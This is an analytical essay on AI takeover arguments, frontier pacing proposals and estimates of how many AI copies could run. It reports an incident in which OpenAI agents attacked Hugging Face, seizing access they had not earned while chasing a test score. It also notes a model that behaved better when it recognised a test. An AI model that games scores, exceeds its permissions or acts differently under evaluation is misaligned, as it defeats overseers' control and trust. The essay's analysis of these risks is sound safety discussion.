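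Pachocki also argues for continuing quickly because people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend them against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. It needn't be circular if defenders only have to match the most dangerous existing systems, because they could stop there. But if each company counts its rivals' next models among the dangers, companies following this argument would never have a reason to stop. In a companion post, which Kahn also describes, OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself.

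### Where Amodei and Pachocki differ on slowing down

Six days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind because of AI's growing part in building its successors, for which he cited Pachocki, and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that with current models to study, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

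The attack doesn't fit well with what Amodei wrote in January. He describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed its own members for a test score, which looks more like single-minded pursuit of a narrow goal than a strange idea picked up from science fiction. The attack is also mixed evidence for his critics, because the agents kept to their limit on manipulating people. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, whose training was supposed to make such behaviour very rare.

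Both men now want to slow AI development without stopping it, and want rules that bind every developer. Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety staff, explained why a company finds it hard to act alone. In a post quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), he wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But Lawfare points out that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages rivals from cooperating on safety.

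Pachocki and Amodei differ most on AI that does AI research. Pachocki considers it the only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier, and he wants to put an automated researcher to work on alignment. Amodei says companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Pachocki wants governments everywhere to make international coordination a top priority. Amodei wants coordination too, but he also wants companies in democracies to agree on limits among themselves, and he would keep the restrictions on chip exports while the United States talks to China. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Altman quickly said OpenAI would do the same.

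Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei proposed to regulate the speed of a race his own company was winning. That is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### How much slower

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He says that the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and societies make, and that the right ones can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains, fairly, that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Choices can matter a great deal even if none of those now available makes the risk small, and Pachocki's account of alignment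 and monitoring suggests that developers don't yet have the methods they would need.

Amodei now proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also put off starting to train its next model by at least six weeks.

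Even if each voluntary 14-day wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, Anthropic would need about 26 of them to gain one of the extra years that Amodei hoped for in September. Each wait would actually gain less, because people and older models could continue the research in the meantime. With the 60-to-90-day waits in the law he proposes, delaying four to six models would be enough, so the law could make a serious difference that the voluntary wait can't.

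Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he ought to stop the car. One possible answer, from Pachocki's essay, is that safety methods such as chain-of-thought monitoring came out of the same advances that made models more capable, so developers who stop may never learn enough to continue safely. But developers could also learn a great deal by studying the models they already have, which Amodei himself calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

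## The case that ability and numbers would not bring power

Karnofsky, Amodei, and Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with enough ability or enough copies could take power if it tried. Other researchers take advanced AI just as seriously but reject a premise of this argument. Some deny that ability alone brings power, while others deny that advanced AI would be a single mind, or that it would need aims of its own.

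### Why ability might not turn into power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known of these views in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that capability brings power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

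In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, losing control of AI would take two steps. An AI's capabilities would first bring it a great deal of power, and it would then use that power against human interests. People who fear superintelligence mostly think nobody can prevent the first step, so they rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to limit the power that AI systems get, and they expect much less from alignment.

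Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that AI will far surpass human intelligence. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI and people who use AI. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that there was no reason for evolution on the savanna to push human abilities to their limit. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that human ability depends on tools, not on biology. But they concede that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If many other jobs were like chess, people with AI would still match AI alone, but only by following its recommendations.

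A capability also has to pass through four stages before it changes much. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and organisations and laws adapt. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how fast developers could expand road testing. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

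Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control with methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Auditors can test a system before and during use, monitors can raise alarms when it behaves oddly, and circuit breakers can stop it automatically, as they halt trading in stock markets. Under the rule of "least privilege", an AI gets only the access its task requires. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that would lose most of the benefit of automation and people would end up approving actions without checking them. They expect market pressure to bring about much of this control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could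 help find out whether it is.

### How the normal-technology view has fared

The economic evidence still fitted their view in May 2026, when the journalist Derek Thompson examined it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) and agreed with them about jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) summarise his case in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. National averages are a weak test, though, because they could hide very fast change inside a few companies.

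AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but that doesn't refute their view either. They wrote in 2025 that no breakthrough should count against it, because they predict slow effects, not slow progress. A computer can check a proof, so a new theorem needs none of the trials and permits that a new drug needs. AI has done less well in open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in a test of open-ended AI research.

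Some of Kapoor and Narayanan's other claims about ability look weaker. In 2025 they described unreliability as a major barrier to useful AI agents. A year later Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out, with colleagues, that Google's "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and that nobody outside Google could check the code. But they acknowledged growing evidence that agents could work for very long periods on certain tasks without getting stuck.

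They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. By 2026 the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with teams of professionals, so this prediction has held, but only narrowly. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is harder to check because the experiments they discuss involved small stakes, such as a £20 bonus.

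Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about control has held up worst. They expected organisations to give an AI important work only after it had proved itself on lesser work. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face took access they had not earned in this way, even though "least privilege" and monitoring were already familiar ideas. Good behaviour on lesser work is also weaker evidence if an AI can recognise a test and behave better during it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes could. The attack was far from a takeover, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call it an engineering failure that developers can learn from. But it shows that an AI can gain power without anyone deciding to give it any. Kapoor and Narayanan had already conceded in May that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the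 point applies equally to an AI acting on its own.

Slow institutions also offer little protection if an AI needs only one that moves fast. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 and its successor need only one company and one government, so they don't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt anything. AI companies are among the quickest to adopt their own products, and they use AI to write most of their code. This is the most serious problem for the normal-technology view, because the essay's evidence about slow adoption comes mostly from places where mistakes have serious consequences and regulators are watching.

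theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it can, AI could also do much of the work of adoption, such as redesigning a factory or preparing an application to a regulator. That would remove some delays but not all of them. An AI might write a drug application in an hour, but it couldn't make patients recover faster in the trial or give itself the regulator's approval.

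Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious in their claims about AI that improves itself. In 2025 they said self-improvement would not change their conclusions, because the most important limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" self-improvement produces a discontinuity.

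### Preparing for harm instead of restricting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. The alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands. After the first internet worms, people improved browsers and operating systems, paid outsiders to report flaws, and gave defenders the same automated tools that attackers used, rather than restricting access to computers. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, both of which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

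They think nonproliferation would fail because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that made nuclear controls partly enforceable. Models whose weights anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain little time unless governments kept making them stricter. They also worry that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, which they consider a greater danger than a rogue superintelligence.

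This argument works better for ability than for numbers. Only the owner of an enormous datacentre can run millions of copies of a genius-level AI, so the need for chips physically limits who can do it, even if restricting chips is a poor way to keep a dangerous skill from criminals.

Resilience would help against rogue AI too, since an AI attacking a power grid would face the same defences as a person. It would help less if the AI already worked inside the company or government that ran the grid. Resilience also depends on governments doing a great deal of ordinary work, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments' record is "underwhelming". In May 2026 they were still waiting for the US federal government to take concrete action on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support.

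### Many minds instead of one

Another objection is that the scenario misunderstands intelligence. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, all members of a research team at Google, make this argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a 2026 essay in *Science*. They reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself until it far surpasses humanity. They say intelligence has many dimensions and comes from interaction, so it isn't one quantity that a machine could simply have more of. They also find the term "human-level" unclear, because they think human intelligence already belongs to groups more than to individuals.

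Their evidence is partly historical. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds, not from better brains. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do what no single member could. The Sumerian system of grain accounts worked even though a scribe who kept them didn't understand what it did for the economy.

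Evans and colleagues also point to an experiment on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Two of them had studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with other researchers and found that the models' reasoning resembled a conversation between several people who question and correct each other. When the researchers encouraged this kind of conversation, the models' answers to hard problems improved. Rewarding correct answers was enough to produce the habit, which Evans and colleagues call a "society of thought", even though developers hadn't trained the models to argue with themselves.

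Evans and colleagues expect the same pattern on a much larger scale, with eight billion people eventually working alongside trillions of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part, let the copies disagree, and combine the results. Developers mostly align models by training them on people's judgements of their answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt this can work for billions of agents. They want "institutional alignment" instead, in which agents fill roles with fixed rules. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury must do, whoever fills those roles. Governments would use their own AI systems to check those of companies and of other branches of government. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination. People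 would hold some of the roles throughout the system.

Agents already split up tasks and work in teams, as Google's did, so the description of AI as a collective looks right. But a collective can still be dangerous. Evans and colleagues themselves say that a corporation or state acts with a "collective agency that no individual member can fully control". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a small collective with a common aim. Karnofsky never assumed a single mind. The objection is therefore much stronger against the lone superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument than against a country of geniuses.

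The experiment on reasoning models doesn't help much here either. Several voices inside one model can catch each other's mistakes, but they all come from the same weights and needn't have different interests, so a debate among them isn't a check by a separate party. Checks between AIs require auditors that would act against the systems they audit, which depends on whether different copies and models have different aims. The essay shows why such institutions would be useful, but it gives little evidence that anyone will build them in time.

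### Services instead of an agent

Eric Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that a very capable AI need not have goals of its own. He proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which people could get everything they want from superintelligence through a collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited resources and then stops.

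Drexler's clearest example is translation. A superb AI translator might need a lot of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends once it has turned one text into another. Training it harder on that task would make it better and cheaper without giving it any reason to acquire money or avoid being shut down. Philosophers often say that almost any level of intelligence could serve almost any goal, usually to warn that a brilliant AI might have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that the same principle allows a brilliant AI to have a small, finite one.

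AI research could work this way too. One service might design training methods, another might test them, and others might design chips or check results. Together they could improve AI very quickly without any single system rewriting itself. Since these services could also build new services on request, Drexler thought a general agent that transformed itself would offer "no compelling value". He expected competition to push people to give AI control of fast tactical decisions, but not of strategy, where quality matters more than speed. A system that could make excellent strategic decisions could suggest options instead, and leaders would probably want to keep the final choice.

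Drexler didn't think this would make AI safe. Bad actors could use the services, and somebody could use them to build a dangerous agent. He argued that powerful services would come first, so people would have equally powerful AI to defend themselves by the time such an agent appeared.

The proofs of famous open problems fit Drexler's model well. A person supplies a conjecture, the system returns a proof, a computer checks it, and the system needs no plans beyond that. Drexler was also right that AI would automate AI research bit by bit, and that progress might be surprisingly fast. His *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* restates the model for large language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

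Developers have nevertheless built much more general systems than Drexler recommended. They train one broad model and use it for translation, programming and agents that work for long periods with wide access to computers, rather than building a narrow system for each task. Customers want such agents because dividing a job into safe pieces takes time and skill, and an agent can do the dividing itself. Drexler did allow for agents with limited tasks, so the popularity of agents doesn't completely refute him. But events don't seem to be following the order he expected. The same models provide both the services and the agents, so the agents have arrived while many of the defences are still missing. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals and power grids remain at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

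The attack on Hugging Face also shows that limiting an AI's task may not be enough, since a higher score on one test is about as narrow as a goal can be. Drexler would answer that a proper service also has limits on its resources and access, and that these limits failed. That is true, but his proposal then depends on developers being able to enforce such limits on very capable systems, and whether they can is much of the dispute over control.

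Drexler's argument about strategy has a similar gap. Leaders may insist on making the final choice and still lose control if they can no longer judge the options, as happens in *AI 2027*. Drexler replies that developers can train an adviser to predict the results of each option without training it to get its advice accepted. But he concedes that competition might favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing". A company that sells advice also has an obvious reason to prefer an adviser whose recommendations customers accept.

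## Whether one system can be both better than the best people and cheap to copy

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacentre" would have limited computing power, so the more each copy needs, the fewer copies can run. A developer might therefore have to choose between an AI that is better than any person and an enormous number of copies, for instance if the AI can only outperform the best people by using a huge amount of computing power on each question.

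### A famous proof at an unknown price

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people have ever written, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

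Claude had quickly become much better at this. In August, Anthropic staff asked it to attempt the same problem, but it soon gave up and turned to an easier question, according to Scientific American. If the hypothesis is true, the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Anthropic called this result an unintended by-product of the request. Three months later, Claude and Alpöge had the whole proof. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says that a week before the announcement forecasters still didn't expect a proof until 2035.

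Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much computing power the proof took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a blog post, points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed this. If the proof took a whole datacentre several weeks, that datacentre could run only one mathematician of this quality at a time, not a million.

### A day of expert physics for $2.33

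*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, collected from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A world expert in the right speciality could typically solve one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialities would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run its own programs, got 49 of the 50 right. The run cost $116.28, or $2.33 per problem. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the specialists rechecked and found the errors in their own solutions.

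The problems ranged from fluid flow to black holes, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. They conclude that the best agents match world experts at calculation within a speciality and exceed every individual in breadth. So a single cheap copy is already better than the best people in one respect, its breadth.

Each agent took the test only once, and a few answers may have leaked because some of the specialists had used AI to work out their own solutions. A bigger limitation is that the specialists contributed mostly "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with a known technique, because they were free to publish their important results themselves. Such calculations come late in research, after somebody has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it, and turned the question into something a person or a computer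 can calculate.

Chandra and colleagues find current agents weak at these earlier stages. When they ask agents to suggest new problems, the agents dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. In their experience, agents also rarely do what a good researcher does when stuck, which is to switch to a related problem that is easier but just as interesting. They present these as impressions, not measurements. Claude did make such a switch in August, when it dropped the Riemann hypothesis for an easier question and made real progress on that question, but one case is little evidence of how often agents choose well.

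### Best in some fields but not in all

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software and all with checkable answers. They find that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

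Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half working days. Amodei's definition requires the AI to carry out tasks that take days or weeks as a smart employee would, and an employer wouldn't keep someone who failed half the time. How much the failures matter depends on whether anyone can detect them. If a computer can check the result, the developer can try again, and a 50% success rate means two attempts on average instead of one, as long as the model doesn't fail for the same reason each time. That doubles the price and halves the number of copies free for other work. If nobody can easily check the results, nobody can tell which half of the finished work is wrong.

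METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of the results. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Part of the explanation is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. A computer can mark millions of attempts at a proof or a program, but it can't mark a choice of research direction, because the choice might take years to pay off and experts may disagree about whether it did. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He means this as a warning, since a lot of AI research can be tested,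 but it also implies that the methods would be limited on work that can't be.

An AI can beat everyone at proving theorems and still be worse than a competent graduate student at deciding which theorem to prove. A total score across fields would hide this weakness. The stages of a research project depend on one another, so strength in one can't always make up for weakness in another. An agent that calculates perfectly but can't choose its problems needs a physicist to choose them, and the supply of physicists is limited. Amodei's definition requires superiority in *most* relevant fields, which allows for some weaknesses. But nearly every field requires choosing problems well, so weak judgement would matter more than, say, poor knowledge of geology. On the public evidence, current models don't yet meet his definition, though they may be close to or past that level in mathematics and programming.

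AI could gain good judgement before long. A week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters expected it to take about nine more years.

### Counting copies by their tokens

The most direct way to estimate the number of copies starts from tokens. A developer's hardware can generate a certain number of tokens per day, and a model needs a certain number to do what a researcher does in a working day. Dividing one by the other gives the effective workforce, which is the number of human workers whose output the copies could match:

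effective workforce = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, did this calculation for OpenAI. They estimate the company can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. They take the other number from a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours.

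10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million researchers

The estimate allows for a researcher-day taking ten times more or fewer tokens, so it ranges from the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so even 2 million would be an enormous increase.

The half million is the least reliable part of the estimate. A model that writes that much in eight hours may not have achieved what a good researcher would in a day. The calculation also assumes, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. It therefore takes for granted that quality and number can go together, which is the question at issue.

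The central estimate of 20 million is also in human workers, and fewer copies could do the same work because Amodei's geniuses think 10 to 100 times faster than people and don't sleep. At ten times human speed, a copy running around the clock does 30 eight-hour days of work every 24 hours, so about 670,000 copies would match 20 million workers. At a hundred times human speed, about 67,000 would. Both numbers fall short of the "millions of instances" in his definition. The top of the range, 200 million workers, would be nearly 7 million copies at ten times human speed, which fits the definition.

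Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could deploy 7 million digital workers. It estimated the company's daily tokens in two ways. It first used reports about OpenAI's hardware to estimate that the chips for running models could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. It then got about 20 trillion from the number of messages ChatGPT sends, and settled on 19 trillion.

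Epoch AI first estimated the tokens in a working day from the speed of human thought. At about 380 words a minute, a person gets through roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's token output equivalent to 80 million workers. But a token from a model may not be as useful as a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also looked at METR software tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on each of these tasks, or 0.8 to 8 million for eight hours of human work, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. The figure of 7 million combines the two approaches, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

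### Checking the count against the price

The physics test provides another check on the size of the workforce. Chandra and colleagues recorded that GPT-6 Astra wrote 920,000 tokens over the 50 problems, or about 18,400 for each expert-day of work. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would equal the work of about 540 million experts, well above the top of Chan and colleagues' range. But Astra also read 36 million tokens, including papers, the output of its programs and its own earlier work. If those count too, each expert-day takes about 750,000 tokens and the workforce drops to 13 million, about a fortieth of the first figure.

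Prices avoid this problem, because a customer pays for both reading and writing. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on computing at $13 billion in mid-2025. If that is a yearly rate and all of it went to physics problems at $2.33 each, it would pay for about 15 million problems a day. This is close to Chan and colleagues' 20 million, but some of the agreement must be luck, because the price includes OpenAI's profit margin, the spending also pays for training, and a typical problem takes an expert a day at most.

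Longer research tasks cost more. On *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a set of tasks that cover a physics project from beginning to end, the same model at the same setting cost $26.91 per task on average. Half the tasks cost less than about $15, but one in twenty cost more than $90. If each task were also worth one expert-day, the same spending would buy only 1.3 million expert-days of work a day.

### Why "worker equivalents" can mislead

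Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million worker equivalents covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could take over the jobs of 7 million people. Epoch AI states this main condition prominently, but one reader thought that talk of worker equivalents probably does more harm than good, since most people will remember the number and forget its conditions.

The condition makes a big difference because people and models are good at different things. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would think while doing the same job, so OpenAI's chips can do the work of a vast number of translators. But they can't do the work of even one person on a task that the model fails at however long it works, such as designing a test that METR would want to use. An average over all tasks describes neither case. The number of equivalent workers is still useful for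 a task that models do well, as long as the task is named.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one copy. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller counts those as a hundred individuals, because the count concerns the roles AIs play in people's lives, but also considers measuring total computation instead. For estimating how much a country of geniuses could get done, the amount of work is a better measure than the number of copies, because it stays the same whether a developer runs a few fast copies or many slow ones. The number of separate sessions matters more for supervising them.

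### Karnofsky's method with today's numbers

Karnofsky calculated his figure of several hundred million copies differently, as he explains in a footnote on Cold Takes. He started from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain to estimate how much computing AI will need. He assumed training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ operations and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second.

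10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used in training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. According to a footnote, the developer might choose fewer, larger copies or more, smaller ones.

Real training runs have turned out much smaller than he assumed. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that figure includes the later stages of training, and many of the models used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Claude Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

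With 10²⁶ operations instead of 10³⁰, Karnofsky's method gives about 30,000 copies running for a year, which is a ten-thousandth of his original number and far below the counts based on tokens.

| Calculation | Available | Needed for one worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky on Cold Takes, 2022 | 10³⁰ operations in total | 10¹⁴ operations per second | 300 million for a year |
| The same method with Kaplan's figure | 10²⁶ operations in total | 10¹⁴ operations per second | 30,000 for a year |
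| Epoch AI, by comparison with the brain | 10²⁵ operations a day | 10¹⁵ operations per second | 100,000 |
| Epoch AI, by tokens | 19 trillion tokens a day | 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 7 million |
| Chan and colleagues, by tokens | 10 trillion tokens a day | 500,000 tokens a day | 20 million |

The gap between 30,000 and 20 million comes mostly from which chips each method counts. Karnofsky's method counts the computing power used to train one model. The token method counts the chips that serve customers, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips for running models perform 10²⁶ operations every ten days. Over a year they perform about 36 times as many, which raises the count from 30,000 copies to 1.2 million. A copy that runs day and night at human speed also works the equivalent of three eight-hour shifts a day, so 1.2 million copies do the work of 3.5 million people.

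The remaining difference is a factor of about six. Karnofsky's assumption implies that eight hours of human-level thinking takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, while 20 million workers sharing 10²⁵ operations a day would each get 5 × 10¹⁷. That difference is within the factor of ten that Chan and colleagues allow. The two methods therefore roughly agree when applied to the same chips and hours, even though one is based on the brain and the other on measurements of language models.

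The reason to expect millions of copies has changed, though. Karnofsky and Amodei both reasoned that the cluster that trained the model could run them. But if a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes three months, the same hardware could run only about 130,000 copies at once, using Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each copy needs. The other millions would have to run on chips that now serve paying customers. Those customers already want more than they can get, and in May 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer that used all its chips for its own research would have its 20 million workers, but it would give up most of its income.

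### What better copies would cost

None of these calculations covers the cost of running an AI that surpasses the best people. If such an AI needed 100 times as much computing power for each task as the models behind the estimate, Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million workers would fall to 200,000, with a range of 20,000 to 2 million. If each copy worked around the clock at ten times human speed, fewer than 7,000 copies could do the work of those 200,000 workers.

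That would defeat Karnofsky's argument in its original form, at least for a while, but it would do less damage to the idea of a country of geniuses. Each of the 200,000 copies would outdo the best human experts, and together they would still greatly outnumber the researchers at all the leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues remark that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. A developer might therefore gladly accept fewer copies in exchange for more capable ones.

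The copies would also still be profitable at 100 times the price. A day of expert physics would cost $233 instead of $2.33. Epoch AI puts a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour, or $400 to $800 for eight hours. A superhuman worker would cost less than that, so a developer would want to run as many copies as it had chips for.

The factor of 100 is only an illustration, and the evidence on the real one is mixed. A developer can buy quality with a larger model, which makes every token more expensive, or by letting a model think for longer, which takes more tokens. On *FrontierPhysics*, the average cost per task ran from $0.41 for one of OpenAI's smaller models to $26.91 for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting. That is a factor of 66 between models that are all on sale at the same company. But in the other physics test, better answers came much more cheaply:

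| Agent in the test by Chandra and colleagues | Correct out of 50 | Cost per problem | Tokens per problem, read and written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | 0.75 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | 4.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 | 12 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $0.75 | 21 million |

Astra solved nearly twice as many problems as DeepSeek's model for about three times the price. It also beat Claude Opus 5.5 for half the price. Astra's tokens cost roughly 85 times as much as DeepSeek's, but it needed so few of them that most of the price difference disappeared. A stronger model spends fewer tokens on wrong approaches, which can offset much of the cost of its extra size.

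Better training can also improve a model without making it more expensive to run. Kaplan says improved algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in ability, and the modest size of Anthropic's training runs is consistent with that. The factor could be close to 1 if AI passes the best human experts mainly through better training, but far more than 100 if it does so by thinking about each question for weeks.

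Even if the Riemann proof took a very large search, that search could have used only a small share of a developer's total capacity. If a line of Lean takes about 20 tokens, the finished proof came to 340 million tokens. Suppose that Claude wrote a thousand times as much while working out the argument, including failed attempts. That would be 340 billion tokens, or about 3% of what Chan and colleagues think OpenAI can generate in a day, so hardware like OpenAI's could support around 30 such efforts every day. The multiple of a thousand is a guess, and an unreleased model might take far more computing power per token than ordinary ones.

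### How fast falling prices would restore the number

If surpassing people did cost 100 times as much at first, the number of copies would recover as computing got cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold each year, which would offset a 100-fold increase in about 3.3 years. Chan and colleagues use a faster rate, with better software alone doubling training efficiency every four and a half months. If the efficiency of running a model improved as quickly, the recovery would take two and a half years.

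Actual prices have fallen faster still. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found the price of reaching a given score on a test falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. A 100-fold drop takes about two years at the slower end and about eight months at the faster end. The fastest rates are a poor guide to a country of geniuses, though, because they come from particular tests, and a small, cheap model can sometimes match an older model's score on one test without matching its general ability. Two to three years is a more reasonable guess for a 100-fold drop.
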